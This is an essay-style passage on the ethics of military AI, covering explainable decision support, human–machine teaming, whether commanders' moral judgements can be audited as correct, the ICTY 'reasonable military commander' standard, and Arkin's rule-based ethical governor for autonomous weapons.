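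Wood's worry also concerns armies as institutions. A ministry might buy an explainable system, treat the purchase as an "ethical check box", and then shorten training or move operators between systems they barely know. Laboratory experiments with individuals cannot test whether this happens. Official texts do not currently encourage cutting training. The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 asks states to train personnel to understand their systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it is uncertain whether armies under pressure will keep paying for that training.

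Engineers are in a better position than officers to use explanations because they have time, often know the right answer, and can run the software again. Wood is therefore probably right that engineers benefit most. But they too can misjudge what they have built. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which experts vastly overestimated how well they understood methods they had helped to design.

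Engineers also seldom test whether other people understand their explanations. Suh and colleagues, who work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre with US defence funding, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a title or abstract with terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation with people.

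The true share of papers that test explanations with users is almost certainly higher, because the search terms left out "user study" and "participants", which are common terms for such tests. Suh and colleagues say that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Even on that estimate, most of the methods an army could buy lack evidence that they help people.

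Existing tests are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and others relied on only two or three experts. Many studies measured little more than whether participants found the output explainable. This does not show whether decisions improved, because a satisfied user may still follow bad advice. DARPA's programme tested explanations on an unusually large scale.

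### The handler and the dog

Wood would rather rely on human–machine teaming, in which a person trains with one system for long enough to know its habits. He compares this to the way a combat dog's handler works with the dog. A good handler can tell when the dog will obey and when it may not, even without knowing what it is thinking. An animal psychologist might know more about why dogs behave as they do but predict this particular dog less well. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six ways of sniffing, including one for when he suspects there is food nearby and another for when he has found something disgusting to roll in. Wood could describe these to a stranger, but a note that Buddy sniffs "faster and more frantic" around food would be useless to someone who has never seen him sniff normally.

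The example supports the value of experience, but it does not show that reasons are unimportant. Wood can predict Buddy by recognising why he is sniffing. Software offers no such natural cues, so a handler can learn how a system behaves only from what its designers choose to display, such as confidence scores, warnings or heatmaps. An explanation may therefore be part of what a handler becomes familiar with. Wood and Rebera allow for this when they write that explainable AI might help people get to know a system, though it cannot be the whole of that process.

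Familiarity is also less reliable with software than with a dog. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain systems within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version, whereas a dog does not change overnight. Dog handlers see the results of their predictions every day, but the operator of a loitering munition may never learn whether the truck carried a rocket launcher. Without that feedback, long experience can make operators more confident without improving their skill.

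Wood's main historical case is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. Wood attributes the mistake to overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and bad communication, none of which an explanation would have fixed. Kahn and colleagues write instead that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

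The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the crew trusted the system too much, they needed more scepticism, but if they wrongly overruled it, more scepticism would have made things worse, and a display of why the system classed the aircraft as civilian might have helped. Both accounts support Wood's broader point that the crew and the system worked badly together.

### When to use an opaque system at all

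A handler's skill matters only after someone has decided to use the system. Wood and Rebera propose that, by default, commanders should not deploy opaque systems. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. They would let a commander hand a task to an opaque system only if the commander expects to run out of judgement otherwise and no transparent system or colleague can take the work. In their example, a commander facing an enemy who is mobilising on several fronts could let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles and drones in order to concentrate on everything else.

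In this scheme, explanations have a modest use before deployment, when they help a commander decide where and for how long to use a system. They cannot supply the honesty to admit exhaustion or the courage to refuse a task. This position is more moderate than Wood's in 2024, but it is stricter about the systems themselves, since anyone who wants to use an opaque one bears the burden of proof.

Nobody can measure how much judgement a person has left. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that runs from 100 to 0, and say that a commander who delegated correctly should end the day close to 0. Such a commander would have almost no judgement left for a surprise at midnight, and would depend most on the opaque system when least able to notice its mistakes. They reply that superiors should take decisions away from people who are unfit to make them, but in their own example the superiors are overloaded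 too.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an experiment on teaming. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked through command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped to validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean six million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians would mean four million.

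After the cadets had chosen, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths. Thirty changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Many were probably returning to what they already believed, since 16 of the 30 ended where they had begun. Some cadets said they did not trust the robot on moral questions, and one wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness".

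Three months of working with the assistant did not make the cadets immune to its influence. It may have made them more or less open to it, but Tossell and colleagues cannot say which because they had no comparison group of cadets meeting the assistant for the first time. In the drone experiments, each photograph had carried one of two symbols, so a participant who gave way to the robot was either right or wrong. The cadets' dilemma had no established correct answer, so the researchers could count changes of mind but could not tell whether they were mistakes.

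## Can a moral judgement be marked correct or incorrect?

Like the researchers who tested the cadets, an auditor reviewing a real strike may have no agreed answer to mark it against. Four objections suggest that more evidence would not supply one. First, moral judgements may only express attitudes, which are neither true nor false. Second, sometimes every option may be wrong. Third, some options may be impossible to rank. Fourth, people can reach a good verdict for bad reasons. These objections do not fit together well, though they are often combined into the claim that morality has no right answers. Someone who says that every option was wrong is treating a moral claim as true, which is inconsistent with the first objection.

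One imagined case can test all four. A company of soldiers holds a village and has promised to protect the residents. Every night the enemy fires rockets at the company from a rocket store beside a clinic. The clinic holds twelve patients and staff. The commander can strike the store now, which would probably kill several people in the clinic. Waiting two days until the clinic is empty would probably cost the lives of several soldiers. Withdrawing would spare both groups but leave the villagers to the enemy. A decision-support system recommends the strike. The store is a lawful target, so the main legal question is whether the expected deaths in the clinic are excessive.

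### Judgements that express attitudes

The British philosopher Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that moral judgements cannot be true or false.

1. A statement can be true or false only if it is true or false by definition or some observation could count for or against it.
2. Definitions do not settle whether the strike was wrong, because someone can accept any factual description of it and still deny, without contradiction, that it was wrong.
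3. No observation settles the question either, because two people who agree about every rocket and every death may still disagree about the strike.

Therefore, "the strike was wrong" is neither true nor false.

Ayer thought that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the person stole the money. The word "wrongly" expresses disapproval, much as a tone of horror would. Expressing a feeling is different from reporting it. A yawn that expresses boredom is not true or false, although the statement "I am bored" is. On this view, an auditor who writes "incorrect" beside a commander's decision has only expressed a feeling about it.

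Even if Ayer is right, auditors can still check a great deal. He believed that most apparent disputes about values are really about facts, such as what a person intended or knew. People who share a principle can also argue about whether an action falls under it. If the commander had no evidence that the building held rockets, an auditor could prove this, and everyone who accepts the rule of distinction would have to condemn the strike. This approach works less well for proportionality, because calling the expected deaths "excessive" is itself a value judgement.

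The argument's weak point is its first premise. That premise does not seem to be true by definition, and no observation could confirm it, so it fails its own test. Later expressivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes, have mostly dropped the premise and start instead from the connection between moral judgement and action.

Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, treats moral questions as questions about what to do and how to feel. To think an act wrong is, roughly, to think that whoever did it should feel guilty and that others should resent it. Gibbard compares such judgements to plans. If you take cake I had hoped to have, I may resent it at first, then reason that you had as much right to it as I did. Judging my resentment unwarranted is like planning not to feel it, and the feeling may fade.

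A complete scientific account of the commander would include the thought "I ought to wait", but not a fact that made the thought correct. Gibbard does not conclude that the question of whether to wait is meaningless, because the commander has to do something about the rockets, and putting off the decision amounts to waiting.

Blackburn, in *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023), argues that expressivists can also call moral views mistaken, a position known as quasi-realism. On Blackburn's account, once a person has made up their mind about a moral judgement, there is no further question of whether it is true. An auditor who decides that the strike was wrong must therefore think that anyone who defends it is mistaken. Blackburn considers saying that each side has its own truth a way to avoid deciding. The dialogue gives stamping on babies for fun as an example of a plain wrong, and none of its three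 speakers disputes that it is wrong.

Expressivists face a well-known difficulty because people sometimes use moral words without expressing an attitude. An officer might say, "If striking beside the clinic was wrong, then striking beside the school was wrong too", without condemning either strike. "Boo to the strike" makes no sense after "if". Blackburn replies that such sentences help people test whether their attitudes fit together. If two strikes were alike in every relevant way, an officer who condemned one and approved the other would have a "fracture" in their attitudes. Auditors can look for such fractures in a commander's record whatever they think about moral truth.

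Expressivists have more trouble explaining how people can doubt their own deepest values. A quasi-realist can admit that more information or more sympathy might change a particular judgement. But some values may be so basic that a person would keep them through any change they would consider an improvement. The philosopher Andy Egan objected that quasi-realists can think other people are mistaken about such values, but not that they themselves are. An audit board may have a similar problem if all its members come from one army, because they may share an assumption about the worth of enemy civilians that only an outsider would question.

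Expressivism therefore affects what auditors mean by "incorrect" more than whether they can use the word. It offers no method for resolving a disagreement that remains when two auditors agree on all the facts. Those who believe in independent moral facts have no agreed method either. Ayer pointed out that when they appeal to intuition, they have no test for deciding between conflicting intuitions.

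### Dilemmas in which every option is wrong

Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, compares moral conflict with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. People who discover that two of their beliefs cannot both be true tend to doubt at least one of them, and once they decide it is false, they no longer hold it. But someone who can satisfy only one of two desires may go on wanting the other thing and regret missing it. Williams thinks duties are more like desires in this respect. People who have acted for the best may still regret the duty they neglected and try to make it up to those they let down.

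Williams's extreme case is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who killed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Even if Agamemnon believed he had done the better thing, Williams writes, only a "glib moralist" would call him irrational for lying awake at night.

An argument for true dilemmas can build on this.

1. A commander can have several duties that no available option would fulfil together.
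2. Choosing the best option does not cancel the duties that it leaves unfulfilled.
3. It is wrong to leave a duty unfulfilled, even for the sake of another duty.

Therefore, a commander may do wrong whatever they choose.

In the clinic case, a strike fails the patients, waiting fails the soldiers, and withdrawing fails the villagers. An auditor who accepts the conclusion would have to mark every option incorrect, so the mark would no longer help tell a good decision from a bad one.

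One reply is that dilemmas are logically impossible. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, sets out the problem for two duties, and it works in the same way for three. Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for protecting the patients, the soldiers and the villagers. Write O for "it ought to be that" and ◇ for "it is possible that". The commander's situation is then

$$O(a),\quad O(b),\quad O(c),\quad \neg\Diamond(a \wedge b \wedge c)$$

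If duties add up, the commander has a duty to protect all three groups, which gives O(*a* ∧ *b* ∧ *c*). But if people only have duties they can fulfil, the commander has no duty to protect all three, which gives ¬O(*a* ∧ *b* ∧ *c*). These results contradict each other.

Williams avoids the contradiction by denying that duties combine. The commander ought to protect each group, but it does not follow that the commander ought to protect all of them. Beirlaen replies that people often need to combine duties. Suppose Smith has a duty either to fight in the army or to perform some alternative service, and as a pacifist also has a duty not to fight. Smith obviously ought to perform the alternative service, but this follows only from combining the two duties. Beirlaen would therefore let duties combine only when the person can fulfil them together.

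Because of this restriction, an auditor who is told that there was no good option should first check whether anyone looked for other options. If the commander could have moved the patients to a cellar across the village within an hour, it was possible to protect everyone, and the commander had a duty to do so.

Ruth Barcan Marcus, who also defended dilemmas, argued that a moral code can give rise to dilemmas and still be consistent. Greenspan (1983) explains the argument with a doctor who has two patients in equal need and can save only one. The doctor ought to save each of them, but the code is still consistent because people could obey all its rules in other circumstances, for example if a second doctor were there. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Marcus also held that guilt can be appropriate in a dilemma. If Marcus is right, the conflict at the clinic, which arose because the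 enemy put rockets next to patients, is no evidence that the auditor's standard is faulty.

A conflict of duties can also have a clear answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses an example from Plato, in which a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. People should return what they borrow, but returning the weapon would be wrong. Similarly, the commander should wait if waiting risked only light wounds to a few soldiers and the strike would probably kill everyone in the clinic.

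The third premise is also open to doubt. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines a genuine dilemma strictly, as a situation in which people do wrong, and deserve blame or guilt for it, whatever they choose. Sayre-McCord argues that a person may owe an apology without having done wrong. A driver who misses lunch with a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital should explain and apologise, but nobody would blame the driver. Regret is therefore weak evidence that someone acted wrongly.

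An auditor can handle this by asking separately whether the commander chose acceptably and what the army now owes the people it harmed. Even after an acceptable strike, the army might owe the patients' families compensation and the kind of honest account that Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family did not receive.

Auditors can also find fault in a true dilemma. They could condemn the doctor who saved neither patient, and they can ask how the dilemma arose. If the commander had ignored a warning that the enemy was moving rockets in beside the clinic, an auditor could condemn that earlier decision even if all three later options were equally bad.

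### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one. Isaiah Berlin defended it in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), arguing that values such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that people then have to give up some of one for the sake of another. If the patients' lives, the soldiers' lives and a promise to villagers have no common unit, the commander cannot simply add them up.

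People can still compare many things without a common unit. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, points out that one career can be better than another even if "goodness as a career" is only a list of considerations such as salary, interest and time for family life. Comparison is harder when each option is better in some respects and neither seems better overall. Joseph Raz and others have used what Chang calls the small-improvement argument to show that such options need not be equal.

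1. Striking is neither better nor worse than waiting.
2. Striking with a bomb that spares the clinic's generator is better than striking with the planned bomb.
3. Striking with the bomb that spares the generator is still not better than waiting.

Therefore, striking and waiting are not equally good.

If they were equally good, the slightest improvement to one would make it the better option, just as a single gram would tip an evenly balanced scale. An auditor would then have no basis for calling the strike better than waiting, worse or just as good. Chang discusses four explanations of such cases:

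| Explanation | What it implies about striking and waiting |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but nobody knows which |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate whether one is better, because "better" has borderline cases |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equal, and nobody can compare them |
| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equal, but people can still compare them |

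Raz holds that such options are incomparable. Chang argues that some are "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare, in addition to better, worse and equal. She thinks that people can justify a choice only between options they can compare, so if a strike and a delay were incomparable, the commander could not justify choosing either over the other.

In war, the most natural explanation for a hard choice is ignorance. The commander may not know how many rockets are in the store or whether the enemy will fire them tonight, and better intelligence might make the choice easy. A question can also have an answer that nobody will ever find, and this could be true of purely moral questions. Two auditors who know all the facts and still cannot rank the options might be missing the right answer.

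In Chang's counterexample, a person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to believe that one of the drinks tastes better to this person without their being able to tell.

Taste is a special case, though, because people have authority over what tastes better to them. Chang therefore adds the example of a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work in depth and concludes that neither shows more talent. Its members base this conclusion on positive evidence, not just uncertainty. But committees make mistakes, and wars rarely allow such thorough study, so ignorance remains more likely in the clinic example than in the tea example.

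Chang uses a chain of small changes to show that such options are comparable. If the store holds two hundred rockets, the next case is the same strike on a store of 199, and so on down to a single old rocket. Waiting is clearly better than killing patients to destroy one old rocket, so those two options are comparable. Chang's argument assumes that one small change in a single respect cannot make comparable options incomparable. If so, the strike remains comparable with waiting as the rockets are added back one at a time, up to the full two hundred.

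Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on vagueness, as the puzzle of the heap does. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains one by one leaves no heap. Similarly, each missing rocket might make no noticeable difference even if the options stop being comparable somewhere along the chain.

An auditor can leave this dispute open, because both sides condemn the strike at the end of the chain, which kills patients to destroy one old rocket. The objection from value pluralism applies only to close cases. An auditor who suspects that a case seems close because facts are missing should look for them before accepting that nobody could have ranked the options.

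### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

Two commanders in the same position can reach the same verdict even though only the first has judged well. Suppose both wait. The first has asked who is in the clinic and decided that the patients' deaths would be excessive. The second waits because the patients belong to the commander's own ethnic group, and would have struck otherwise.

1. Two people can reach the same verdict, one for good reasons and one for bad reasons.
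2. The quality of a judgement depends partly on the reasons for it.
3. A mark based only on the verdict would be the same for both people.

Therefore, such a mark leaves out part of what makes a moral judgement good.

This argument is sound, and the omission matters in practice. The second commander will probably choose differently next month, when the clinic treats other people. The classifier that relied on copyright tags to recognise horses had the same weakness.

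A good decision can also have a bad outcome. A careful commander might confirm that the clinic is empty and order the strike, but a family might take shelter there seconds before the bomb lands. An auditor who looked only at the deaths would condemn the commander's good decision.

However, reasons are much harder to examine than verdicts. Gibbard describes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that people mostly reach moral conclusions through quick emotional intuitions and construct their reasons afterwards. Haidt compares them to lawyers defending a client rather than scientists following the evidence. Reasoning can work better when people have enough time, want to be accurate and have no earlier judgement to defend. An officer under investigation usually has one, so the officer's account may be as unfaithful as some of language models' explanations.

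Haidt's claim is about how people usually judge, which Gibbard notes is a separate question from how they ought to judge. But it does suggest that records made before the strike are better evidence of a commander's reasons than a statement made afterwards. If the log shows that the commander asked for the number of patients and the time needed to move them, those facts probably mattered to the decision. Auditors can also compare the commander's other decisions, much as they would test a targeting assistant by changing only the neighbourhood. If a commander waits beside one group's clinics but strikes beside another's in otherwise similar circumstances, those decisions reveal a reason that the commander is unlikely to mention in a statement.

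It still makes sense to mark verdicts. Deliberately killing a child who poses no threat is wrong, and an auditor can know this without studying the killer's reasoning. If an argument for killing the child seems careful, the sensible conclusion is that it contains a mistake.

### The reasonable military commander

Lawyers have had to judge close cases without an agreed theory of value. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations court for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. It found the extreme cases easy. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing a field nearby.

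For cases in between, the committee listed questions that the rule of proportionality leaves open. They include how to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians, what to count, over what area and period, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces. Henderson, in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, discusses whether to count "reverberating effects", which appear only in the long term. For example, destroying the village clinic might leave a whole district without a doctor for months. Counting the deaths that follow could make an otherwise acceptable strike excessive.

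The committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give military advantage and harm to civilians the same relative value. It also expected commanders with different training, combat experience and national histories to disagree in close cases. It suggested that the law should use the values of a "reasonable military commander". Reasonable commanders could still disagree in close cases, but in many others they would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

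Under this standard, an auditor asks whether a reasonable commander could have thought the expected harm acceptable. Several different decisions may pass, so the auditor does not have to decide which was best. The test also depends on what people could know at the time. In the 2003 trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, judges at the same court asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected.

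The committee's report is not binding law. Schwabach notes in *NATO's War in Kosovo and the Final Report to the Prosecutor* that the prosecutor's office does not make rules, though its work may influence how the law develops.

One of the committee's hardest cases shows how much room the standard leaves for judgement. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia while a passenger train was crossing it. At least ten people died. According to NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, the pilot saw the train less than a second before the first bomb hit and could not divert it. The bridge was still standing, so the pilot aimed a second bomb at the far end. The train had slid forward, and the second bomb hit part of it too.

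If Clark's account is right, nobody could have stopped the first bomb after seeing the train. But before releasing the second, the pilot knew that a damaged passenger train was on or near the bridge. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* argues that Clark's explanation suggests the pilot understood the mission as destroying the bridge however many civilians died, which would violate the principles of distinction and proportionality. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless, but they did not recommend an investigation.

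NATO showed journalists the cockpit video of the attack, but a German newspaper later reported that it had played at three times normal speed, which made the train seem to approach much faster than it did. A NATO spokesman told Amnesty International that analysts sped up the tapes because they had so many to review. An auditor who relied on that video would have underestimated how much time the pilot had, and might have excused a decision that a reasonable commander would not have made.

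The standard has two serious weaknesses. The first is that it gives priority to soldiers' values, although the committee expected human rights lawyers to weigh civilian harm differently. If "reasonable" meant only "typical", an army whose officers all cared too little about civilians would set its own standard. Auditors therefore have to judge what is reasonable, and cannot simply survey officers. The second weakness is that the range of acceptable decisions is wide, so many doubtful strikes escape condemnation.

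Whether an attack was proportionate also reveals little about the commander's reasons. Someone who struck the store out of hatred for the patients might order the same attack as a reasonable commander. The duty to take precautions partly fills this gap, because an auditor can check whether the commander fulfilled it even when the decision was within the acceptable range.

### What an auditor can condemn

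Different versions of the clinic case lead to different findings:

| What the commander did | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Bombed the clinic in order to kill the patients | The decision was wrong, whatever the reasons |
| Killed patients to destroy one old rocket | No reasonable commander would have done this |
| Struck although moving the patients would have taken an hour and endangered nobody | A clearly better option was available |
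| Struck beside one group's clinic but waited beside another's in the same circumstances | The commander applied the standard inconsistently |
| Struck without asking who was in the clinic, which turned out to be empty | Nobody was harmed, but the reasoning was bad |
| Struck after checking the target and the alternatives, because the rockets were killing soldiers every night | The decision may be acceptable, and so may waiting |

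In the last version, an auditor should not mark the strike as the only correct answer, or as incorrect merely because the auditor would have waited. The auditor can still examine the commander's reasoning by checking whether the commander had an up-to-date patient count, considered each option seriously, gave similar weight to similar lives, and would have changed the decision if the facts had been different. A commander who fails these checks has judged badly, even if others could have defended the same strike.

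Ranking software can make a close case look settled. Suppose the decision-support system scores striking at 0.72 and waiting at 0.70. To do so, it must have put patients, soldiers and villagers on one scale, using weights from its designers or training data. If the two options are really on a par, the 0.02 gap does not mean that striking is better, but a hurried officer may treat it as a reason to strike.

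A faithful explanation could reveal the weights. The auditor would then have to judge whether a reasonable commander could accept them, and could rerun the software with slightly different weights. If a small, equally defensible change moved waiting to the top of the ranking, the original ranking would be a poor justification for the strike.

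## Can moral judgement be written as rules or learned from examples?

Engineers have tried two ways of setting the weights in software that scores a strike at 0.72 and waiting at 0.70. They can write the weights themselves, along with rules about when the weapon must hold fire, or they can train the software on judgements people have already made.

### The ethical governor

The best-known rule-based design for a weapon is the "ethical governor". The roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in 2009 with US Army funding. The governor is named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Every proposed use of lethal force has to pass through it, because it sits between the software that proposes to fire and the hardware that fires.

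Arkin calls the rules constraints. Each is a prohibition or an obligation, and its record states where the rule comes from, what it means in English, whether it is active, and when it applies. The prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when

$$\text{TargetDiscriminated} \wedge \text{TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark}$$

which means that the system has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Constraints from the law of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them takes permission from two people. Constraints from the rules of engagement, an army's own orders about the use of force, can change with each mission.

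The governor works through its checks in a fixed order:

1. A human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and there is a military need for it.
2. The system has identified the target with more certainty than a threshold set before the mission.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation requires an attack. Permission alone is not enough.
5. Some combination of weapon and release point would destroy the target without too much harm to civilians, given the target's importance.

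If a check fails, the weapon does not fire. When a constraint is the cause, the governor reports which one.

Arkin's team tested the prototype on a simulated drone. In one test the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack at the third check. In another it found an enemy convoy with a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi nearby. The governor searched for a point where the drone could release a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building. It found one and allowed the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

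It could do so because of a small table with five levels of military importance and four levels of civilian harm, in which each cell reads "permissible" or "forbidden". At the second level of importance, for example, low harm is permissible and medium harm is forbidden. The entries were hypothetical, but a real governor would need a table like it, and whoever filled it in would be deciding in advance which deaths count as "excessive". An auditor who objects to the deaths in the taxi can point to the cell that allowed them and ask who wrote it, which would not be possible with a trained network that gave the same answer, because it would have no such cell.

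Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that the system would also message military lawyers for review after an action. He did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design.

*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* points out that the governor only has to do better than the average soldier. Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians. That figure is worrying, but it covers acts such as kicking people and needlessly damaging property, so it does not measure how often soldiers choose unlawful targets, which is the mistake the governor could prevent.

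The prototype also assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately. A rule against attacking schools would not have protected the school in Minab if the governor had relied on the outdated American database.

Rules can also be too blunt. In July 2006 American forces watched about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan and held their fire, reportedly because their rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. Some people thought this was absurd and others thought it was decent. Under the laws of war, a protected site can lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes, but Arkin's prohibition has no such exception. A programmer could add one for fighters who fire mortars from among the graves, but would then have to decide how the rule should account for mourners trapped there with them.

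### Is moral judgement codifiable?

Some philosophers think that this process of adding exceptions would never end. Moral judgement is codifiable if it can be stated as rules that people or machines can follow without any further judgement. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that it cannot, and that autonomous weapons are morally objectionable partly for this reason. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) puts the core of the argument like this:

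1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.

Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Most of the support for premise 2 comes from other philosophers. John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a code is, cases will "inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Defenders of moral principles often concede something similar. John Stuart Mill thought that no rule of conduct could do without exceptions, and later writers have added that even seeing whether a rule applies takes judgement. For example, the governor's software is supposed to detect when a soldier has surrendered, but people surrender in many ways, and some only pretend to.

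The British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a compromise in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed a handful of basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing harm one has done and not injuring others. Each duty holds unless a stronger one overrides it, and the duties have no fixed ranking. When they conflict, Ross advises studying the situation as fully as possible and forming a considered opinion.

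A programmer might try to turn this into a sum,

$$\text{score of an option} = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_n d_n$$

where each *d* is how well the option fulfils one duty and each *w* is a positive weight. Ross's list would supply the duties, but nothing in Ross supplies the weights, which depend on the case. The commander in the clinic example would still have to judge how much a promise to the villagers counts against twelve patients.

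Jonathan Dancy's view, particularism, is more radical. He denies that a consideration must always count in the same direction. An order, for example, is usually a reason for a soldier to do what it says. If the order is to shoot prisoners, Ross could say that the duty to obey still counts but that a stronger duty outweighs it. Dancy could say that the order counts for nothing here. Even the sign of a weight in the sum may depend on everything else in the situation, so no list of weights, however long, would be right in general.

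If moral judgements follow no pattern, it is hard to explain how anybody learns to make them. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised this objection in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Children see a limited number of examples of cruelty and then recognise new ones, so there must be some pattern in the examples for them to pick up, even if nobody can put it into words.

The same thought undermines premise 1. A trained network can easily handle a feature that counts one way in one context and the opposite way in another, because such networks are good at combining features. It can also learn a pattern that nobody has written down. Philosophical Disquisitions makes the basic point that a programmer can have a machine infer its own principles from many sample cases. Bellaby (2021) argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that the restrictions of their coding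 prevent autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents, but this is harder to defend for software whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Purves and colleagues could reply that a network which reproduces people's verdicts is still not exercising judgement, but that would be a different argument, which doesn't depend on codifiability.

Another reply accepts both premises but questions whether a weapon needs moral judgement at all. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who thinks it is enough if a conscientious commander uses these weapons only where the weapons can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible. A missile that homes in on military radars far out at sea needs only a rule about radar signals, because the commander has already made the difficult judgement by choosing the place. This works as long as the place stays as the commander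 expected. The argument does not support using a drone to hunt for vehicles on a road used by farmers.

I would therefore be wrong to treat codifiability as a verdict on all autonomous weapons.

 The argument counts mainly against systems like the governor if an army relies on them in places where nobody can foresee the exceptions.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which would apply even to a weapon that never chose a wrong target.

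1. Other things being equal, it is wrong to let something decide whom to kill if it cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such attitudes.

Therefore, there is a moral reason against using autonomous weapons, even if they make the right choices.

They support premise 1 with two human cases. One is a sociopath who follows every rule of war but is unmoved by the deaths. The other is a racist who enlists to kill members of a particular group but shoots only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy.

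The reason is meant to be one that other considerations can outweigh. Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates this by comparing a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks wrong targets 20% of the time with a weapon that has no moral judgement but picks wrong targets 5% of the time. In a thousand attacks, the soldier would hit 150 more wrong targets than the weapon. It is hard to believe that the soldier's better reasons could justify those extra mistakes.

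Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer mistakes about facts and in carrying out decisions, and many wartime mistakes are of these kinds. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes one from Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos, then leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, authorised fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues that weapons in close ground combat lack judgement, and that more data will not supply it. But the mistake that day was about the facts and not Ramos's moral reasons, and Ramos grants that software which flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped.

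Soldiers' motives are also mixed, and armies do not normally check them. The law permits an attack on an enemy combatant whether the soldier fires out of duty, fear or hatred. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this point to argue against Purves and colleagues. A weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for wrong ones either, and the paper argues that this makes it preferable to all but ideal soldiers, since ordinary troops will probably act well but may not.

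The argument also implies that a landmine able to recognise and spare children is open to an objection that an ordinary mine escapes, because only the first chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept this, but add that sparing civilians could outweigh the objection. An objection that counts even slightly against sparing children is probably aimed at the wrong thing. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later proposed a different basis for the unease, that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes.

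Auditors can still usefully examine what a weapon responds to. A classifier that has learned to rely on clothing or neighbourhood is dangerous in the same way as a racist soldier, whether or not it has attitudes.

### Verdicts learned from a crowd

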